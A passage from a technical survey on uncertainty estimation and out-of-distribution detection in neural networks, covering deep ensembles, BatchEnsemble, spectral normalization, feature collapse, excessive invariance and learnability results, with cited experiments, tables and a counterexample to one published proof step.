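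Whether ensemble members share a collapse depends partly on how many equally simple features the data contain. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on synthetic data. When several coordinates were equally simple and equally predictive, independently trained networks relied on different ones, and combining the networks improved accuracy. On a dataset where a few features were noisier and less predictive than the rest, the networks learned essentially the same decision boundary and misclassified the same examples. The experiment measured accuracy rather than uncertainty, but networks with the same boundary can't disagree much about the class. Mukhoti and colleagues give a similar explanation for the two moons dataset, where their ensemble of three networks was uncertain only near the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with an ensemble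 of ten.

Training can also make the members differ. *Agree to Disagree* trains them to agree on the training distribution and disagree on out-of-distribution data. This can overcome the tendency to rely on the simplest feature, but it requires examples of out-of-distribution data, which most single-network methods don't need.

Ensemble members can also agree too much on real data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies networks that process graphs, such as road maps or molecules. On a task of predicting traffic speeds, an ensemble of five networks had an average log loss of 2.39, hardly better than a single network's 2.51. A constant prediction scored 1.37, and a Gaussian process on the road graph scored 0.98. The Gaussian process's uncertainty rose away from the training locations, while the ensemble's stayed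 low nearly everywhere. The task suits a Gaussian process because speeds vary smoothly along roads.

On the other datasets, ensembles did better than the constant prediction but improved little on single networks. For classification, they raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in earlier image studies. Vieira and colleagues link the lack of disagreement to how these networks average information between neighbouring nodes, so the result may not carry over to other architectures.

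### What disagreement measures

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement between ensemble members adds anything to the members' individual uncertainty. They trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared familiar test images with shifted ones, such as pictures of the same classes from another source. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, but among images with the same average member uncertainty, it was nearly the same for both groups.

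This suggests that the softmax-entropy proposition matters less on such data. The proposition applies only when two inputs have similar total entropy but different disagreement, and on average, familiar and shifted images did not differ in this way. But the shifted images all belonged to the training classes, so the result may not extend to a digit network given a picture of a shoe.

Abe and colleagues also found that ensembling and using one larger network improve predictions on much the same images. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, 2024) explain why in a simplified setting, where each model has fixed random features and trains only its last layer. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single infinitely wide one, provided each has more features than there are training examples. The variance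 among members is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, whereas epistemic uncertainty concerns how much it would change with more data.

These can still coincide. If the random features are Gaussian, the variance at an input $x$ is

$$\frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D - N - 1}\left(k(x,x) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*\right)$$

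where $D$ is the number of features, $N$ the number of training examples and $\lVert h_\infty \rVert$ the norm of the infinitely wide model. The expression in brackets is the variance of a noise-free Gaussian process. Under this assumption, an ensemble and a Gaussian process with the same kernel rank all inputs identically, and there is nothing to choose between the two positions except cost. With ReLU features, which are more realistic, Dern and colleagues found large differences between the two variances.

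The size of the disagreement can also depend on a training setting, the scale $\alpha$ of the random starting weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives the variance for an ensemble of models that fit the training data exactly. This variance depends on $\alpha$ and on how far the input extends in directions that the training data leave open. In the toy case, the standard deviation of the log-odds at (2, 50) is $50\alpha$, which is 5 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.5 for $\alpha = 0.01$. Like SNGP's kernel amplitude, $\alpha$ rescales the variance by the same factor for all inputs, so it matters more for deferral thresholds than for detection.

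Young also shows that disagreement can be zero where the label is completely unknown. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines the label at location 1, and all the training data come from location 0. The best prediction at location 1 is (0.5, 0.5). If every member learns this prediction, the disagreement is zero and the split attributes all the uncertainty to ambiguity, even though one observation at location 1 would reveal the label.

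The theorem concerns predictors trained on many related tasks, which lets them find the best prediction where there is no data. Ordinary deep ensembles are not trained this way. But the minimax argument of Liu and colleagues also supports a uniform prediction far from the data, and networks that all predicted uniformly there would not disagree either, though their total entropy would still be high.

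### Less disagreement in larger models

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that disagreement between the members of an ensemble shrinks when each member is itself an ensemble. The mutual information of all the networks is the disagreement between the member ensembles plus the average disagreement within them. As the member ensembles grow, their average predictions approach the same value, so the disagreement between them goes to zero.

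Suppose each network outputs either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) with equal probability. The expected disagreement in a large collection of single networks is 0.37. If each member is instead the average of 12 such networks, the expected disagreement falls to about 0.03, even though the training data are no more informative.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, dividing them into groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups had lower mutual information on house numbers and a modestly lower AUROC for detecting them. Feature collapse does not explain these declines, since the networks were the same throughout and only the grouping changed.

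Something similar happens as single networks get wider. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and found that as their layers widened, the mutual information fell on both digits and unfamiliar images, while accuracy remained stable. Theory predicts this in the limit, because infinitely wide networks with suitable starting weights and learning rates all converge to the same function. The lower scores did not harm detection here, since the AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing rose slightly with width, but a threshold chosen for a smaller model might no longer fit.

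Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network already averages many different subnetworks internally. To test this, he extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network by switching off different subsets of its weights. They disagreed with each other about as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, their average prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's softmax entropy. Kirsch thinks these results support his hypothesis but do not prove it.

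### BatchEnsemble as a cheap substitute

The most practical objection to ensembles is cost. Training, memory and computation per prediction all grow in proportion to the number of members. BatchEnsemble tries to avoid most of this by deriving all members from one shared weight matrix $W$. Member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the weights

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

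where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. In effect, each member rescales the inputs and outputs of the same layer. For a 512 × 512 layer, four separate members need 1,048,576 weights, and BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, only 1.6% more than one network. It can also compute all the members' predictions in one batched pass.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared BatchEnsemble with a single network, a deep ensemble and MC dropout, which makes repeated predictions with random units switched off. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and used photos of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

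| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.893 | – |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.924 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and its detection was no better than the single network's. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its four members had nearly identical weights and made nearly identical predictions, even on shifted and unfamiliar images. Members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both weights and predictions.

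Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations available to separate networks. This alone does not explain the lack of disagreement, because a small set of weight combinations can still produce very different functions. The measured similarity is stronger evidence, although it comes from small networks. The CIFAR-10 comparison used a ResNet-18 trained for 75 passes through the data, while BatchEnsemble's developers reported better results with larger networks and 250 to 375 passes. They did not report disagreement, so it is unclear whether the ensemble members differed more or the larger networks were just better.

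## Does spectral normalization preserve distances in practice?

The residual-block result guarantees that a block roughly preserves distances if its branch $g$ shrinks them. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, point out that this guarantee does not cover the networks in SNGP, DUE and DDU, because they reduce the number of dimensions. They accept that the methods work well and look for another explanation. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on DUQ and DUE. Other experiments raise the question of how much spectral normalization contributes at all.

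### Why fewer dimensions rule out the guarantee

Smith and colleagues prove that no function from $n$ dimensions to fewer than $n$ can be bi-Lipschitz. If such a function existed, its lower bound would give different inputs different features, and its upper bound would make it continuous. But a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1911 implies that any continuous function from $n$ dimensions to fewer must give some different inputs the same features. Smith and colleagues claim only that earlier work on uncertainty overlooked this, not that the mathematics is new.

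DUE maps the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features, so the theorem applies. The upper bound can still hold, but the lower bound, which is meant to prevent feature collapse, must fail for some pair of inputs, however small $L_1$ is.

However, the theorem covers every possible input, including images of pure noise. A function can lose dimensions and still preserve distances within a smaller set of inputs. In the toy case, the feature $x_1$ preserves all distances between points on the horizontal axis. If photographs occupy a small enough part of the input space, a network could keep them apart with 640 features. The theorem removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that collapse affects the inputs a system will receive in practice.

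### Walking away from an image without changing its features

Smith and colleagues also describe how to find collapsed pairs. Near an input $x$, the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix of derivatives, describes how each feature responds to a small change in each input value. With $n$ inputs and $m$ features, at least $n - m$ independent directions $t$ satisfy $J(x)t = 0$. For DUE on CIFAR-10, every image has at least 2,432 such directions. The walk proceeds as follows:

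1. Take a step of length $\epsilon$ in one of these directions. The features change only by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$.
2. Recompute the Jacobian at the new point, because the directions may have turned.
3. Take another step of length $\epsilon$, staying as close as possible to the previous direction so that the steps don't cancel out.
4. Repeat until the walk has taken $N$ steps.

The path has length $N\epsilon$, while the features change by an amount proportional to $N\epsilon^2$. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps keeps the path length the same and halves the change in the features.

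For example, suppose a network computes the single feature $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and the walk starts at (2, 0), where the feature is 4. The feature's derivative is zero at right angles to the line from the origin, and a step of length $\epsilon$ in that direction raises the feature by exactly $\epsilon^2$. Thirty steps of 0.1 raise it to 4.3, and 300 steps of 0.01 raise it to 4.03. Both walks end about 2.7 units from the start.

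Computing the full Jacobian at every step takes too much computation for a large network. The practical version computes only the gradient of one number, the distance between the current features and the original ones. It draws a random direction, removes the part that lies along this gradient, and takes a step along what remains. This keeps the distance roughly constant, though errors accumulate because each step has a finite size. It can also restrict the random directions to coarse or fine patterns in the image.

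### Do coarse differences survive?

Image networks lose dimensions mainly through downsampling, which is equivalent to applying an ordinary layer and then discarding some of the pixels. If a network keeps every other pixel, a row with the values 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 1, the same as a uniformly bright row. If it first averages neighbouring pixels, the row becomes 0, 0, the same as a uniformly grey row. Either way, the fine pattern disappears, but a gradual change from dark to light would survive.

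Smith et al. therefore divide images by frequency, which measures how quickly brightness varies across them. Two layers that each keep every other pixel reduce a 32 × 32 image to an 8 × 8 grid, which can represent only the lowest quarter of the original frequencies in each direction. They hope that residual blocks preserve differences in this low range, so that downsampling can't remove them.

Let $H$ be a filter that removes all higher frequencies, and let $f(x) = x + g(x)$ be a residual block whose branch $g$ shrinks all distances. Smith and colleagues' second theorem states that

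$$\lVert H(f(x)) - H(f(x')) \rVert \;\ge\; L\,\lVert H(x) - H(x') \rVert$$

for some $L > 0$, provided that low frequencies dominate the difference between the inputs to each ReLU. They dominate if the low range contains more of the difference than any other range of the same width.

Smith and colleagues argue that convolutions rescale each frequency separately, batch normalization rescales a whole channel at once, and only ReLU mixes frequencies. ReLU multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which smears content from each frequency into others. They argue that this smearing can only reduce the content of the frequency range that started with the most. The branch would then output a smaller low-frequency difference than it received, so it could not cancel the original difference.

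This step appears to be wrong. A counterexample uses two images of four pixels each, $x = (1, 1, 1, -0.9)$ and $x' = (0, 0, 0, 0)$. The zero-frequency part of their difference is the sum of its pixels, 2.1, which is the largest component because the other three frequencies each have size 1.9. ReLU turns $x$ into (1, 1, 1, 0), which raises the sum to 3. If the branch is $g(x) = -0.7\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, it shrinks all distances as required, but the block returns (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9) for $x$. These pixels sum to zero, so the low-frequency difference is gone and averaging the four pixels gives 0 for both images.

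The idea still works under a stronger condition. Let $\rho$ be the length of the low-frequency part of the difference, divided by the length of the whole difference. A branch that stretches distances by at most $a$ can change the low-frequency part by at most $a/\rho$ times that part's length. The block therefore preserves at least a fraction $1 - a/\rho$ of that length, which is positive if $a$ is smaller than $\rho$. With $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the block preserves at least 44%. In the four-pixel example, $\rho$ is 0.54 and $a$ is 0.7, so the condition fails.

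Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem gives no bound when two images differ mainly in fine detail, and that they could not prove the condition holds at every layer, as it must. Many networks, including the one in DUE, end by averaging each channel over the whole grid. This removes every frequency except zero, so differences that the 8 × 8 grid still represents can be lost.

### Checks on trained networks

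Smith and colleagues trained residual networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10, with different bounds $c$ on the spectral norm and with no bound. They checked whether low frequencies dominated single images and their feature maps, although the theorem concerns differences between images. They tested the theorem's conclusion on pairs of images from the same dataset.

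Low frequencies dominated in 86% of the clothing images, but in only about 20–25% of the feature maps after the first block. The conclusion held much more often. On CIFAR-10, the branches brought the low-frequency parts closer together in every comparison, in all 13 blocks and at every bound. On the clothing images, they did so in every comparison with bounds below 1 and in all but a few with higher bounds.

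These results are weaker evidence for spectral normalization than they might seem, because the CIFAR-10 networks passed just as often without it. A branch can also pass by shrinking differences by only 0.1%, which would still let it cancel nearly all of a difference. The tests also compare familiar images with each other, while feature collapse mainly concerns the distance between a familiar image and an unfamiliar one.

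The search for collapsed pairs is a more direct test. Smith and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images a distance of about 4.47 in input space while trying to keep the features unchanged. The table shows how far the features moved anyway, and the accuracy and detection results for the same bounds. The ranges show the variation across five training runs.

| Bound $c$ | Feature movement in the search | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
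|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.935 ± 0.028 | 0.869 ± 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 94.9% | 0.933 ± 0.026 | 0.873 ± 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 95.8% | 0.941 ± 0.007 | 0.897 ± 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 95.5% | 0.930 ± 0.025 | 0.892 ± 0.005 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 95.6% | 0.923 ± 0.022 | 0.897 ± 0.003 |
| None | 0.67 | 95.5% | 0.956 ± 0.016 | 0.902 ± 0.006 |

Tight bounds made collapse harder to find. With a bound of 0.9, the features moved about a third further than with no bound. But the networks with bounds below 1, which come closest to meeting the theory's conditions, were clearly the worst at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD test. The networks without spectral normalization had the highest average AUROC on both this test and the one with house numbers, although the differences on house numbers are within the noise.

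This is some of the strongest evidence against a simple link between preserving distances and detecting unfamiliar inputs. It isn't conclusive, because the tightly bounded networks were also less accurate and may have learned poorer features. The search results are also hard to compare between networks, because their feature spaces may differ in scale and the table doesn't relate a movement of 0.89 to the typical distance between training features.

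The search results also contradicted the frequency explanation. With a bound of 0.9, coarse changes moved the features by 0.63 and fine changes by 0.90, although the theory predicts that coarse changes are harder to hide. Smith and colleagues say this happened because the search found images that violate the dominance condition in later layers. When they put a low-pass filter after every block to enforce the condition, the search could no longer hide coarse changes, but the filters greatly reduced accuracy.

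### Bounds above 1 and batch normalization

Like SNGP, DUE uses a bound above 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 3 because it is the lowest value that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Any bound of 1 or more allows complete collapse, since a residual branch can then compute $g(x) = -x$, which stretches no distance but makes the block's output, $x + g(x)$, zero for every input.

The bound also applies to each layer separately. In DUE's network, each branch contains two convolutions and two batch-normalization layers, so a bound of 3 on each layer allows the branch to stretch distances by a factor of up to $3^4 = 81$. This limit is not exact because the algorithm only approximates the norm of convolutions larger than 1 × 1.

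Batch normalization subtracts the mean of each channel $i$, divides by the channel's standard deviation $s_i$, and multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma_i$. The largest factor by which the layer can stretch distances is therefore

$$\max_i \left|\frac{\gamma_i}{s_i}\right|$$

A channel with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a learned scale of 0.6 has a factor of 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, roughly the maximum mentioned earlier. Van Amersfoort and colleagues examined 15 wide residual networks trained without spectral normalization and found that 95% of the channel factors were above 1. In SNGP, these layers are unbounded and can undo much of the constraint that spectral normalization imposes. DUE limits the factor by dividing the learned scales when it is too large.

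Smith and colleagues found it hard to train networks with batch-normalization factors below 1, so they moved the normalization layers out of the branches and put them between the blocks. This makes the branches easier to analyse, but a layer between blocks has no shortcut around it. If one of its channels has a factor of 0.01, nothing restores the differences that channel shrinks.

Loose bounds may permit behavior that trained networks rarely show. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, networks with bounds above 1 often violated the low-frequency check early in training but mostly satisfied it later. They have no explanation for this change, which also occurred without spectral normalization. That again makes the normalization look less important.

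### What happens without spectral normalization

The most striking evidence for the constraints is still DUE's test with house numbers. SV-DKL had an AUROC of 0.959 with the constraints and 0.498 without them, while GPDNN had 0.958 with them and 0.876 without.

However, the constrained version used a wide residual network with spectral normalization, while the unconstrained version used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, so the comparison changed the architecture, residual connections and normalization together. An ordinary wide residual network with a softmax layer already reached 0.932 on the same test. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did not report results for a Gaussian process on a wide residual network without spectral normalization.

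Mukhoti and colleagues ran the equivalent test for DDU and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives the AUROC of the feature density.

| Network | Training data | Unfamiliar images | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 |
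| Wide residual network | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.757 | 0.760 |

Spectral normalization usually made little difference in these tests, though it produced one large gain of 0.05. The difference between the two architectures was much larger. Mukhoti and colleagues infer that residual connections, which make the features sensitive to the input, probably matter more than the smoothness that spectral normalization adds. That seems plausible, but the wide residual network is also deeper and more accurate than VGG-16, so we can't tell from the table how much the residual connections contribute.

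Spectral normalization may also help for reasons unrelated to distance. In the test of CIFAR-100 against house numbers, it raised the AUROC of softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854, although this entropy doesn't measure distance from the training data. The AUROC of the feature density, which should improve most if distances matter, stayed the same. Softmax entropy may have improved because smaller weights limit how extreme the logits become.

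### Residual connections do most of the work

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested residual connections and spectral normalization separately, using DUE and the natural posterior network (NatPN). NatPN fits a flexible density to the features and converts it into a number of imaginary observations. It then averages the network's prediction with a uniform one, giving the network's prediction more weight when there are more imaginary observations, so the result is almost uniform where the density is close to zero.

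They compared three versions of each feature extractor: one without residual connections, one with them, and one with both residual connections and spectral normalization. The third version used a bound of 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, the values that gave the best validation results.

In a two-dimensional example with two classes at the same height, the network without residual connections collapsed the vertical direction. Residual connections alone prevented most of this collapse. Adding a loose spectral bound barely changed the features, so the bound may have little effect at the values that work best in practice.

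On images, the full constraint sometimes helped networks trained on digits or CIFAR-10 detect unfamiliar images, but the improvement depended on which unfamiliar images were used. It gave no significant benefit on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Postels and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between the strength of the regularization and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

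The constraint could also reduce accuracy on shifted data. Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on grey digits and tested them on coloured ones, made by setting one of the three colour channels to zero. Colour does not change which digit an image shows, but the networks had no coloured examples to learn this from. If the constraint forces colour into the features, it can move a coloured digit away from the grey digits of the same class, and the network may misclassify it. The detection test used the same coloured digits as unfamiliar inputs, so keeping colour information can improve detection while reducing accuracy.

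Charpentier and colleagues also tested reconstruction, another proposed remedy for collapse. They added a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the input from the features, and included its squared error in the training loss. This should force the features to keep more information, but in the two-dimensional example they still collapsed to a line.

A likely reason is that the reconstruction loss, like the classification loss, is computed only on training inputs. Suppose the vertical coordinate of the training points has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A decoder that always returns zero for this coordinate has an average squared error of only 0.01. Representing the coordinate in the features would therefore barely reduce the loss, even though the coordinate would identify a novel input 50 units away.

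A stronger reconstruction loss made the networks more accurate on coloured digits and improved NatPN's detection of unfamiliar inputs when it was trained on ordinary digits. Neither improvement appeared on CIFAR. The decoder's reconstructions of CIFAR images lacked much of the original detail, which suggests that the features had lost it too.

Other choices had larger effects than the constraints. Charpentier and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and averaged the AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar images. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised this average from 0.817 to 0.902 for DUE and from 0.769 to 0.891 for NatPN's density score. Larger and newer architectures also tended to do better. More features usually improved accuracy, but too many made NatPN's training numerically unstable.

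Training the feature extractor and output layer together, instead of keeping a pretrained extractor fixed, raised NatPN's average from 0.535 to 0.639. Using separate learning rates for the two parts also helped. The choice of prior hardly mattered, and DUE's average stayed between 0.757 and 0.762 across five Gaussian process kernels.

But residual connections don't prevent every failure. With a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NatPN's density score had an AUROC of 0.289 for detecting pictures of faces, which is worse than chance. Faces usually scored as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images.

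### Can a small constant make collapse worse?

As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant makes collapse worse because it keeps outputs close to their mean. The theorem they cite concerns a function $f$ that returns a single number and stretches distances by at most $\tau$. If its input is a vector of independent Gaussian values with variance $\sigma^2$, then

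$$P\bigl(\lvert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x)\rvert > s\bigr) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\tau^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Besides the problem of scale, the theorem applies to only one feature at a time. The identity function has $\tau = 1$, and each of its outputs stays within a few standard deviations of the mean. But two random inputs with 3,072 dimensions are typically about $78\sigma$ apart, and the identity function preserves this distance exactly.

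The argument is also wrong about what spectral normalization does in a residual network. The bound $a$ applies only to the residual branch, so the whole block scales distances by a factor between $1 - a$ and $1 + a$. A smaller $a$ brings both limits closer to 1 and makes collapse less likely. Smith and colleagues got weak detection results with bounds below 1, which suggests that a constraint can be too tight, but lost accuracy explains these results better than concentration does.

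### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these comparisons separates all the factors. A better experiment would use one architecture with and without residual connections, and test each version without spectral normalization and with bounds from 0.9 to 9. It would also vary whether the bound covers batch normalization. Every network would need the same output layer and about 25 training runs, since with five runs the noise on house numbers was larger than most of the differences. Researchers would have to choose all settings without using unfamiliar images and compare networks of similar accuracy.

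They would also need to measure how well each network preserves distances. For each unfamiliar image, they could divide the distance from its features to the nearest training features by the typical distance between training features of the same class. If spectral normalization increases this ratio and detection improves with it, that would support the original explanation. If detection improves while the ratio stays the same, the benefit must come from something else, such as better-behaved logits. If the ratio increases but detection doesn't improve, the network is probably preserving differences that don't help to identify unfamiliar images.

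## Which distances should a representation preserve?

Even a network that preserved every pixel distance between images could be poor at detecting unfamiliar ones, because pixel distance often doesn't reflect what matters in an image. A classifier generalizes by ignoring differences that don't affect the label, such as the exact position of an object. Distance awareness requires keeping differences, including some that the classifier should ignore. With Charpentier and colleagues' coloured digits, for example, keeping colour could improve detection but reduce accuracy.

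### Pixel distance and meaning

A 32 × 32 pixel greyscale photograph, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shows an 8 × 8 pixel road sign in front of a fence. The fence has white vertical slats and black gaps, each one pixel wide. If the camera moves sideways enough to shift the image by one pixel, all 952 pixels that show the fence both before and after the move switch between black and white. The Euclidean distance between the two photographs is therefore at least √952, or about 31. If the camera stays still and someone replaces the sign with another of the same size, at most 64 pixels change, each by at most 1, so the distance is at most 8.

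An extractor that preserved these distances exactly would put the shifted photograph almost four times as far from the original as it would put the photograph of the new sign. If the original is the only training image of this scene, a distance-based score would rank the shifted photograph as more unfamiliar than the photograph of the new sign.

The fence is an extreme case. In a smooth photograph where neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.05, shifting the image by one pixel moves it a distance of only 1.6. The problem is worst for images with fine texture.

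A looser bi-Lipschitz condition allows a better order. By the rule given earlier, the new sign can end up further away only if $L_2/L_1$ exceeds 31/8, or about 3.9. The networks in earlier sections have much looser bounds than this, so they can learn to ignore the shift, but they can also ignore the sign.

The theory behind SNGP avoids the problem by assuming a "suitable" metric. Liu and colleagues define distance awareness using this metric, which is meant to reflect meaningful differences between inputs. For sentences, they have in mind similarity of meaning rather than the number of edits. "The flight is now cancelled" and "the flight is not cancelled" differ by one letter, but a suitable metric would put them far apart. Spectral normalization, however, limits how much each layer can change Euclidean distances, starting from the pixels or word vectors the network receives.

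The guarantee holds in the suitable metric only to the extent that the two metrics agree. Suppose the suitable metric gives the shift a distance of 0.1 and the new sign a distance of 10. The pixel distance is then 310 times the suitable distance for the shift, but at most 0.8 times the suitable distance for the sign. Even an extractor that preserved pixel distances perfectly would therefore have a ratio $L_2/L_1$ of at least 390 in the suitable metric.

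In reply, Fortuin and colleagues, who developed HetSNGP, accept that Euclidean distance between inputs may mean little, but point out that the network still has some freedom to learn features whose distances mean more. Training favors such features because they improve accuracy. If the training classes include several road signs, for instance, the network has to stretch the differences between signs and can shrink the effect of a shift.

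This seems right for a new sign that differs from the known signs in the same ways they differ from each other. But the network learns its metric from labelled training images, so if the new sign differs only in a reflective coating that no known class depends on, training doesn't reward the network for making that difference large.

### Ignoring too much

A network can even ignore differences that determine the label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They looked for changes to an input that alter its true class but leave the network's prediction the same, whereas research on adversarial examples usually looks for tiny changes that alter only the prediction.

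To find such changes, they built an invertible classifier, whose output contains as many numbers as its input. The first numbers are the logits, one per class, and the rest don't affect the classification. They took the logits from one image and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. On ImageNet, the result looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

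The classifier was reasonably good, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues also found images whose logits in an ordinary ResNet-152 nearly matched those of another image, so the weakness isn't specific to invertible networks.

They explain it by splitting the information that an input $x$ carries about its label $y$. With $z_s$ for the logits and $z_n$ for the ignored numbers,

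$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

Cross-entropy training increases only the first term on the right. Suppose half the training images show long, yellow bananas and half show round, green limes. Colour alone provides the label's one bit of information, so the loss doesn't reward the network for also using shape, and the network may classify a round, yellow lemon as a banana.

Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, while the main network learns to make this impossible. All the information about the label must then go into the logits. In the example, this would force the network to use shape as well as colour. The remedy wouldn't help with a difference unrelated to the training labels, such as whether the image is a photograph or a drawing, because that difference doesn't help the second classifier predict the label either.

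Making a network smoother can worsen excessive invariance. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist all small changes, as measured by a fixed norm, were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class. In the road sign example, a classifier that never changes its prediction within a pixel distance of 8 must give the old and the new sign the same label. Spectral normalization at the usual bounds is a much weaker constraint, so the result is a reason for caution about the upper bound, not evidence that SNGP has the same fault.

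### Why detection needs a prior

In the toy case from the first section, the unfamiliar input (2, 50) differs from class B only in its second coordinate. That coordinate might measure lighting, in which case the input is an ordinary member of B, or it might identify a new class. The training inputs and labels are identical in both cases, so any detector makes the same decision about (2, 50) in both and is wrong in one of them. To do better, its developers need a prior, which is an assumption about which differences are likely to matter.

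Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call OOD detection learnable for a set of possible situations if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error in every one as the data grow. OOD detection is not learnable if the set includes every situation, partly because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap.

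Even when overlap is ruled out, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. An algorithm could in principle succeed by memorizing every familiar image, but this would not help in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

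Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result. Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable for an algorithm that may use any decision rule and choose its sample size according to the data. For example, the familiar inputs might fill the interval from 0 to 1, or be a billion points scattered across it, with unfamiliar inputs in the gaps. A sample of a thousand familiar inputs would almost always look the same in both cases.

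They also prove that detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. The algorithm accepts an input only if no permitted unfamiliar distribution could have produced it. With a gap of $\tau$, this means accepting every input within $\tau$ of a training example and rejecting all others. This is a nearest-neighbour rule, so the theorem supports distance-based detection if the developers know a metric in which the gap exists. Detection is also learnable if the probability densities are assumed to be smooth instead of separated by a gap.

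The choice of metric also affects how much data the rule needs. In pixel distance, the familiar scene and the new sign are at most 8 apart, so a rule that rejects the sign can accept a shifted photograph only if the training set contains a photograph within that distance of it. The rule would need separate examples for different shifts and for their combinations with other harmless changes. With features that ignore shifts, it would need far fewer. Good detection therefore depends on ignoring the right differences, and keeping as many as possible can make it harder.

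These theorems concern the worst case over large sets of distributions, and real data may be easier to handle. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors work because real datasets have helpful properties, such as a gap in the features of a suitably trained network.

### Keeping information instead of distance

Some single-network methods try to keep information about the input without fixing a metric in advance. Postels and colleagues' survey of deterministic uncertainty methods describes three main ways to do this, besides the entropy-based training of PostNet, a predecessor of NatPN.

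MIR adds a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features, the approach that had mixed results in Charpentier and colleagues' tests. If the reconstruction loss is squared pixel error, MIR still relies on a choice of metric. In the fence image, leaving out the sign adds at most 64 to the loss, while shifting the fence by one pixel adds at least 952. A network with limited capacity would therefore reduce the loss more by storing the fence's position than by storing the sign.

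DCU builds on SimCLR, a contrastive training method that makes two randomly altered copies of each image, then trains the network to give the copies similar features and to distinguish them from other images. This preserves details that identify individual images, beyond those needed for the label. But the details preserved also depend on how the developers choose to alter the images. Shifting the copies teaches the network to ignore shifts, which is useful here, while changing their colours may remove a colour difference that would have revealed a new class.

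Both methods then score inputs by feature density, as DDU does.

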